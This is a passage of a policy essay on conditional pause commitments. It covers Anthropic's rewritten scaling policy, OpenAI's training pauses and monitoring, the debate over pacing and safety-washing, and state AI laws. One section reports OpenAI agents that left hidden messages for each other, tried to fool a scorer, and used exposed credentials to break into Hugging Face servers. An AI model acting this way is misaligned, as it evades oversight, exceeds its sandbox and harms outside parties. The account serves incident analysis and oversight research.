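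Karnofsky's view is in some tension with Anthropic's official explanation that a "collective action problem" drove the change. That explanation suggests that developers might all accept restraint if they could trust one another, in which case a credible agreement could reduce what each of them would lose by stopping. Karnofsky says that he does not see the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, some developers would prefer the race to an agreement, and only a government could make them stop.

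Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, replied in a comment below the post. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. He had been asking them about an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities, which he thought Anthropic had broken. They disputed that the company had made such a promise, and said that the RSP was different because it was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. He cites a conversation with Hubinger as an example.

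Habryka agrees that the text always allowed revisions. But he objects that people who predicted a revision were dismissed and sometimes insulted, so he considers the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He exempts Karnofsky, whose statements he found clear and consistent over the years.

He also says anyone could have seen that the security goals were out of reach. Employees told him Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He answered that the goal was unachievable and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. They told him to defer to Anthropic's security experts. He now thinks the company's misplaced confidence should make people doubt its judgement on harder problems, such as whether a model has dangerous goals, since computer security is much better understood.

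Habryka is less sure about the safeguards Anthropic did build. He suspects that a determined person can still jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, a small obstacle for somebody planning to make a biological weapon. If so, the RSP's best-known success improved safety less than Karnofsky thinks. But Habryka says he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong.

Hubinger replied that the policy's text was clear and that its plan for reducing risk depended on regulation. Anthropic's account supports the second point. In 2023 the company expected to be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that by the time these applied, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help. The regulation did not come, which left the plan without an important part.

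The policy's text supports Hubinger less well. A careful reader would have found the escape clause, but the opening summary described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. Anthropic also did not use the clause. It rewrote the policy instead, while saying that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". The text allowed Anthropic to revise the policy at any time, but that is a reason not to call the commitment binding.

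The two sides agree on more of the main facts than the tone of their argument suggests. Karnofsky, Habryka, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic left many people with the impression of a binding commitment. Karnofsky also says that in 2023 he already thought protecting models from state-backed theft would be unachievable if very powerful AI came soon. He had assumed that companies would object to goals they could not meet, and that it was still worth starting with agreement about what was desirable. Habryka's charge is therefore strong on what employees told people, while Anthropic's defence is stronger on what the company had formally agreed to do.

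### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more favourable as they studied it. They think that Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise and pause if the safeguards were not ready, at the price of its place at the frontier and, Anthropic believes, of its safety research
- keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not
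- drop the promise, explain why openly and add other measures

They prefer the last, because they would rather have an honest policy than a commitment the company won't follow. They also value what Anthropic added, especially Risk Reports that cover models in internal use and explain why the company went ahead.

Williams and Freund's case against the first option holds only if Anthropic's place at the frontier makes the world safer. A pessimist who thinks the company's success mostly speeds up the race would readily choose that option. Even Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Publishing a report that admits to a high risk would provoke a weaker reaction than breaking a promise to pause, which would attract public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They worry less about this than others do because they never thought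 Anthropic was likely to pause.

Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy and holding the new one in reserve until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He thinks this would not obviously have been wrong. But staff would have had two incompatible plans, and he expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could drop their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. Waiting would have caused some confusion inside the company, but it would also have led to a public decision at the moment of danger, from which governments might have learned more than from a revision made months earlier.

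Anthropic could also have made smaller promises that it was likely to keep, because it would be worse off breaking them than keeping them. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The company instead relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

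Anthropic has met several of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The company had to show that the system found more substantial weaknesses in its weapons classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounties, and had been only moderately confident of success. This is decent evidence that a goal can motivate work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, so meeting them is weak evidence of whether it would accept a large loss.

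### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's prospectus. An earlier version said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The version of 10 November said that the company had done so, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

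Under the old policy, as Karnofsky described it, declaring that a model had crossed a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Under the current policy, the company must do the security, logging and testing work that it had already planned. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. It has to stop only if it is clearly in the lead or all its competitors have strong safety arguments.

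The old promise might not have taken effect in November, because it depended on what a model could do, and Anthropic based its determination on a trend. But the old policy also required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, which would have been difficult with an uncertain assessment. Anthropic would at least have been close to having to choose between pausing, using the escape clause, and defending a debatable reading of the evidence.

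METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, the level that matters for the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. If a pause had depended on the answer, Anthropic would have had a very strong interest in whether the factor was 1.97 or 2.

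These events do not prove that Anthropic dropped the promise because it saw a pause coming and wanted to avoid it. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since early 2025, and says that making it was a long and difficult process. He also insists that the company was correcting a badly designed policy. But Anthropic's actions are consistent with either motive, that stopping was too expensive or that the promise was unwise. Anyone who had relied on the promise would be equally unprotected either way.

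Anthropic is only one company, but its example is difficult for anyone who believes in voluntary promises to pause, because it was the first to adopt this kind of policy, employs many people who worry about catastrophic risk and says safety is central to its mission. Karnofsky does not expect such a policy to make any frontier company slow development significantly on its own. This is a prediction, and companies have since delayed some work for other reasons. Still, a pessimist would be unwise to rely on a promise when its leading author expects nobody to keep it if doing so requires a large sacrifice.

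### What the law could change

A law could address the commitment problem by punishing a company for continuing and by binding its competitors as well, so that it would lose less by stopping. Anthropic's experience is little evidence of whether this would work, because no government had required it to pause.

Existing laws do less than that. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows the state to fine a developer that does not follow its own. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the state can enforce a commitment only while the developer keeps it in the framework. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, so breaking a commitment in the RSP would not necessarily break the law.

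Securities law may have had more effect on what Anthropic disclosed. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination appeared in a filing for investors, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Securities law can make a company disclose that it has reached a threshold, but it does not make the company stop there.

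Liability for harm could more directly raise the cost of continuing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed safety regulations. Amodei also wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it from taking a small chance of an enormous disaster.

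Williams and Freund had argued that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, independent auditing, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz interprets the stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. That position is consistent with what the company has argued since February, and it makes the content of any law more important than further promises from Anthropic.

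A legal duty would also have weaknesses. Legislators can amend a law under pressure from industry, just as a company can amend its policy, although they usually have to do so in public and with opponents present. Officials may be slow to enforce a duty that would cost a major company billions of dollars. An American law would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping only against other companies it covers. Amodei thinks the US has enough of a lead over China, and enough other ways to restrain it, to take reasonable precautions. He has not proposed a long stop, and that lead might not be enough for one.

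## Pauses and slowdowns that companies have carried out

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, although no law required it to. Anthropic kept training, but proposed a slower pace for the whole industry and took some small steps towards it on its own. An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face prompted most of these actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

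On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve an answer called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

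Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in OpenAI's internal store of software packages. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

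On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Others joined in, hoping that records of earlier ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked, and by the next afternoon they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because it might help the group. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

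The evidence for this account is good. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removals. They did not investigate OpenAI's planned fixes, so the evidence about those comes mostly from the company.

OpenAI had missed a chance to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out the package store. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July. OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face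 the next day. It later found that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running them on these tests.

### The summer pause

OpenAI's first response was to stop its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also quarantined the weights of the internal model that had driven the attack.

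The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August was narrower. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Other research continued if it met the new security requirements. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that the models were aligned. The large run was still on hold on 26 August.

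During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped it check its understanding of the incident. The new network controls should prevent a single breach from giving a model access to the internet. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

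OpenAI reports that these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic, its main rival, did not join the slowdown and said at the time that it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### The September pause

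The second pause came after an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI had given the agent an offline copy of the web to search but had left a gap in its filters. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued for two and a half hours after the first alert. Under the August rule, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner if the alert was of the most severe kind.

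OpenAI stopped that run first. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause did not cover work on less capable models. Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to break through its own defences.

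OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full pause may have lasted only about six days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by the time work resumed, OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training.

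OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access to the model, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

### The part that thresholds played

Neither pause began because a model had crossed a written capability threshold. If Kahn's date is right, the summer pause started before 7 August, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI gives both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the threshold may have affected how long some restrictions lasted. The September pause began because OpenAI had wrongly assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet.

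The threshold delayed some work on Astra, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of the model with tools. This conditional pause worked as its designers intended, and defenders can fairly count it as a success, though it affected only part of the work on one model.

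The two larger pauses were responses to models' misbehaviour rather than to their reaching a capability threshold. A company could also make misbehaviour a trigger for pausing, and OpenAI's rule for severe alerts comes close to that, but such a trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong. In both cases, an agent had already reached the outside world, though OpenAI could still stop it. Pessimists expect that a developer would be unable to stop a sufficiently capable model.

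### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September Dario Amodei, who had not paused Anthropic's training, called on the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

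Under pacing, as he describes it, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

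Anthropic immediately committed to only one part of the plan, embedded evaluators. These are outsiders, from organisations such as METR, with ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They had begun work at Anthropic by November. Their duties do not include stopping a training run, but they could verify promises that people without such access cannot check.

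In his November essay, Amodei promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He calls this an experiment and a "first small step". The company can still use older models for that research, and the new one for other work, such as alignment. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it substantially.

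### How much time the wait would buy

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 km/h to 85. He supposes that Anthropic has six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop its AI, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

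Häggström calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, research would continue with older models. Suppose that each new model makes research r times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of w days, the company does work that would have taken w/r days with the new model. Over n generations, the total delay is therefore

delay = n × w × (1 − 1/r)

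The speeds in this table are illustrative, and the totals are for six generations.

| Effect of each new model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 17 days | 72 days | 108 days |
| Twice as fast | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| No research possible without it | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

Häggström's figure of 85 km/h is about right on fairly generous assumptions. If a new model arrived every three months and doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would slow the car from 90 km/h to about 84 km/h.

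Amodei's case for pacing depends on a much longer delay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn much from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if companies spent it on alignment. The 14-day rule cannot provide a year on any of these assumptions. The longest wait he initially proposes for the law would provide a year over six generations only if each new model made research more than about three times as fast.

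The rule could still help by giving evaluators two weeks to examine a model before it works on its successor. OpenAI's monitors could have caught the Hugging Face attack within that time. But someone has to run the monitors and act on the results, and OpenAI took more than seven weeks to act fully on signs its staff had seen in May.

Amodei's argument about the value of extra time also supports a halt. If researchers can learn so much from current models, they could study them for years without building stronger ones. He still rejects a halt, partly because he expects great benefits from AI. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He therefore objects that Anthropic will not adopt even the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do too.

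### Short stops and long ones

OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. The company accepted delays, extra computing costs and, by its own account, a competitive disadvantage, while at least one close rival carried on. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI resumed after fixing faults that its engineers could identify. This matches the case in the earlier example of the commitment problem where a company loses less by finishing the safeguards than by abandoning its promise.

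Pessimists want development to stop until somebody can show that very powerful AI would be safe, which no known fix would achieve. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run came closest to this, since the company wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing. The hold lasted longer than the two-week pause, but OpenAI kept training smaller models during it. Competitors could also gain much more from a pause of several years than from a two-week one. OpenAI now argues for shared limits partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. In September, the company said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, which suggests more short pauses.

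## The political effect: whether conditional pauses give cover to racing

OpenAI's pauses did not end the race between developers, and some critics think that conditional pauses help to keep it going. They call this safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing: a company looks careful enough that people stop demanding more. As a causal claim, the charge is that governments would be more likely to impose a halt, or at least a serious slowdown, if companies had never published these policies. This could happen in four ways:

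- Legislators hear that companies have a responsible plan and feel less need to act.
- Staff, donors and critics accept work that they would otherwise oppose.
- Talent and money go into tests and company policies instead of arguments for slowing down.
- Lawmakers copy what companies already do, which does not include stopping for long.

### How large the effect would have to be

A policy can have a political cost and still do more good than harm. Let p be the chance of a halt if companies had published nothing, and d the amount by which their policies lower that chance. Let c be the share of the risk that the policies remove if no halt comes. If a halt would remove all the risk, the policies do net harm when

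d > (1 − p) × c / (1 − c)

The figures below are illustrative and assume that p is 10%.

| Share of the risk that the policies remove | Fall in the chance of a halt that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5% | 4.7 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points, which is the whole chance |
| 90% | No possible fall would be enough |

How much the political charge matters therefore depends heavily on the technical objections. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to refine the idea of RSPs, thought that very good ones could cut the risk perhaps tenfold (Christiano, 2023, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*). Anyone who agrees can largely ignore the charge. Pessimists think the policies barely reduce the risk of a model seizing control, so for them even slight political harm would matter. The political effect would count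 in the policies' favour if they make a halt more likely, as their defenders hope.

### What legislators heard

Some of the earliest complaints were about the name. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue between two people who work on AI safety, one speaker objected that the name implies that developers can scale responsibly and should normally keep scaling, and proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. The other agreed that this was better but said it left out the safeguards. Christiano partly agreed with the objection. He wrote that if good policies still left a 1% chance of extinction, people could reasonably deny that the companies were being responsible, and that a name that gave a false sense of security would do harm.

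The name "responsible scaling policy" probably had little effect on the law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different names, and California's legislators used the term "frontier AI framework".

A more serious complaint in the dialogue was that advocates defended an ideal policy while companies adopted weaker ones. METR had described what a good RSP would contain. Anthropic's actual policy postponed setting the standards for its most dangerous models, which the first speaker called an IOU on the most crucial decisions. An official who had heard about the ideal policy might give Anthropic credit for it. Campos made a similar complaint at the time.

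There is little direct evidence that any of this reassured legislators, and some evidence that it did not. In August 2024, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The governors kept both bans from becoming law. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, mainly on the grounds that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. That objection does not imply that companies were already doing enough, although his public reasons may not have been his only ones.

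The timing gives the charge more support. In a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation seemed roughly at their peak. Prominent scientists had recently begun to warn of catastrophe, and the British government was about to host its AI Safety Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, alleges that Anthropic used its commitments in that period to argue for voluntary measures, when governments were more open to stricter ones. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had wanted to make such commitments more likely to become law, and asked how its statements had made regulation less likely. His question is fair, since showing that the policies displaced a stricter law would require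 identifying officials whose minds they changed.

### Staff, donors and critics

There is better evidence that the policies made people more willing to work at AI companies, or to stop criticising them. Someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous might still help build it if the company has promised to stop in time. Mowshowitz describes the RSP as a de facto compromise of this kind. Habryka says it gave Anthropic's employees "social license" and that people criticised them less as a result.

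Ó hÉigeartaigh alleges that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss critics. Thomas largely accepts both claims. He says the RSP definitely played some role in recruitment, though a widespread belief that Anthropic would not advance the AI frontier mattered significantly more. He also expects that staff did use the RSP to dismiss critics, and includes himself among the employees who, in hindsight, acted poorly. Such an admission from a current employee is fairly strong evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks it plausible that the commitments helped Anthropic raise money from safety-conscious investors, but he has not confirmed this, and Thomas would not discuss fundraising.

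Ruben Bloom, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier. After it did, he says, the RSP became the new reason to worry less.

It is much harder to say how many people would have acted differently. In the comments below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says that people made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky guesses that this is partly true, but he is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen and cannot recall any from his own experience. Another commenter points out that Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic, which is a reason to treat his judgement with some care. Still, the critics are making the claim, and they could support it by naming people and the decisions they made. Anthropic also offered high pay, interesting work and a chance to influence the leading models,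 so many people might have joined anyway.

The first speaker in the 2023 dialogue worried about roughly this outcome. The other speaker put the chance at about 60% that Anthropic would produce tests and fairly specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, if it did not need ASL-3 first. The first speaker feared the other 40%, in which the policy won Anthropic the support of leaders in AI safety but the tests and safeguards never appeared. Anthropic did need ASL-3 within two years, so the forecast did not strictly apply. But the company never clearly defined ASL-4, and eventually dropped the level.

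This speaker also feared that critics would lose their chance to object, because most people in AI safety already worked for AI companies and more of their careers would come to depend on good relations with those companies. This fear has proved only partly correct. Many people condemned the February 2026 rewrite loudly and publicly, but Anthropic kept it.

A written policy can also make it easier to withdraw consent. The other speaker valued RSPs partly because they give employees something specific to cite when they object internally or report wrongdoing. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise only because it had published one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less, and one reader of Mowshowitz's post was upset that people were punishing Anthropic more than a company that had never taken safety as seriously.

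### Where the talent and money went

In the same discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argues that conditional commitments diverted the AI safety field from a better plan. He says that about three years earlier, one group wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and they should slow it down directly. Another group thought this premature, and wanted companies and governments to agree to stop later if certain tests came out badly. According to Habryka, most of the field's resources went to the second plan, mainly to organisations that could write the tests, such as METR and Apollo Research, and to work inside companies. When a commenter objected, he estimated the share at around 60% of talent and funding.

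That number is an impression, and several people disputed it. The commenter who had objected said that many researchers were working to understand or reduce misalignment, and that METR and Apollo had moved away from this strategy at least a year earlier. Karnofsky replied that interest in capability tests came before conditional commitments, and that the tests attracted more resources throughout and had other uses.

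Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said it had fairly consistently aimed to work out how dangerous current and near-future systems are, so that the world is not taken by surprise. She allowed that she may have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. She also said that only two or three of METR's staff had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed 14 who had been around the field for years, but Barnes argued that most of them had not held such jobs. Both may be right, because they were counting different things. Habryka's complaint concerns generalists and good communicators, whom a campaign for a slowdown would need, at least as much as engineers.

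Habryka had also said that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP. After Karnofsky objected, he said he had overstated the ratios and that the policy probably drove something like 15% to 20% of the work there. He also thinks almost half of all safety talent works at Anthropic. On those figures, Anthropic accounts for at most 10 of the 60 percentage points, and nearly everybody else in the field would have had to work on conditional commitments to supply the rest. The figures are consistent only if the 60% mostly describes people and money outside the companies.

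Some independent evidence suggests that policy advocacy has been short of people. In *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes*, Greenblatt worries that work at AI policy organisations is neglected because it gets less emphasis and seems lower status. He encourages people to consider it, partly because these groups have had surprising success against heavily funded technology companies. But he does not blame conditional pauses for the shortage, and a researcher who enjoys designing tests might never have become a lobbyist.

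The money spent on testing has also helped the case for a halt. Pessimists now cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason to stop, and much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation that included METR staff. Habryka is probably right that some talent went to a plan that failed by its own standards, but it is far less certain that the same people would otherwise have won a slowdown.

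### From company frameworks into law

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a requirement to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation. This leaves open how much of the conditional pause became law.

| Law or code | What it asks of large developers | Whether it can force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Only if the developer's own framework promises a stop and the developer leaves the promise in place |
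| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No general power to order one |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | An audit can expose a failure but does not itself stop work |
| EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Proceed only if the developer judges the risks acceptable | Yes on paper, but the developer sets the criteria |

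California's law makes a developer describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it tests for them and which safeguards it applies. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

Before signing New York's law in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that weakened it, bringing it close to California's and removing the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The remaining duties are to publish and report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois legislators went further than California in one respect. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes their act, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

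The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to a conditional pause. Companies that sign its safety chapter use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.2, they agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, then assess the risks again. The commitment covers development as well as release, which no American state law does. But under the preceding measure, each company defines its own risk tiers and explains how it will decide what is acceptable, so a company could satisfy the Code with criteria that its models are unlikely to fail.

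The AI Act behind the Code has more force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall the model. It could end a model's sales in Europe, but a company training a model in Texas could continue training it.

Karnofsky thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require existing practices than new ones, because they care enormously about not slowing the industry down. But when California and New York settled their laws in late 2025, most published company policies set conditions for halting development, and Anthropic's still contained its promise to pause. The states adopted the duty to publish but left out the duty to stop. Reluctance to burden the industry explains that choice better than a weak example from companies does, and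 that reluctance might have been just as strong if no company had written a policy.

Other critics object to companies shaping the rules at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's September plan for pacing consists of proposals that benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise when they get in the way. Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei probably believes what he says. He especially doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervision works, he says, because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators whose salaries are matched by the company's backers will not be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's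 relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

Amodei's November proposal for federal legislation would address part of this criticism by making auditing and embedded evaluators compulsory. It does not address the complaint that a company leading the race is helping to write the rules. Karpf would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

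### The case that the policies laid groundwork

Christiano never offered RSPs as an alternative to regulation. He thought that some companies would not adopt them, that nobody would oversee them adequately, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He thought a sufficiently competent state would have regulated immediately in 2023. He expected RSPs to make regulation easier by showing officials which precautions were practical, giving companies and regulators experience, and making it respectable to say that development might have to stop. He said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder.

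A commenter on his post wrote that RSPs had "'safety-washing' spelled all over them", and that Anthropic had ignored established ways of managing risk in favour of its own. The commenter argued that if governments made that framework compulsory, they would create a perception of safety and distract people from stopping the harm. On this view, writing RSPs into law, which defenders count as a success, makes the problem worse.

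Karnofsky's main reply is that there was almost no support for a halt that RSPs could have displaced. He has seen roughly no interest among policymakers in deliberately slowing AI down, and rather more in rules based on tests and safeguards. He thinks this should discourage people who wanted an immediate pause even more than it discourages supporters of RSPs. Habryka disagrees, saying that politicians have shown more interest in direct measures than in conditional ones. He cites SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, and proposals for a moratorium on new data centres.

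SB 1047 complicates both Habryka's and Karnofsky's arguments. It included the direct measures that Habryka wants, but it also required developers to write safety protocols and state when they would shut a model down, which is close to an RSP. Its passage through the legislature suggests that there was more political support for regulation than Karnofsky allows, and that one bill can include both RSP-like duties and stricter ones.

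Another critic, I.M.J. McInnis, objects that Karnofsky treats political will as something companies can't influence. Companies help to create it, and Amodei has often used his essays to dismiss a pause. Mowshowitz also faults Anthropic's leaders for rarely describing the situation with proper urgency. These are strong objections to how Anthropic has talked about stopping, but not really to conditional pauses, since a company could publish thresholds and safeguards while campaigning for a halt.

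Even some defenders of RSPs now doubt that the groundwork for regulation will be used. Hubinger wrote after the February rewrite that the regulation on which RSPs depended was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He may have been too pessimistic. The following summer, OpenAI and Amodei both asked for binding federal rules, and members of Congress proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

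### Telling cover from groundwork

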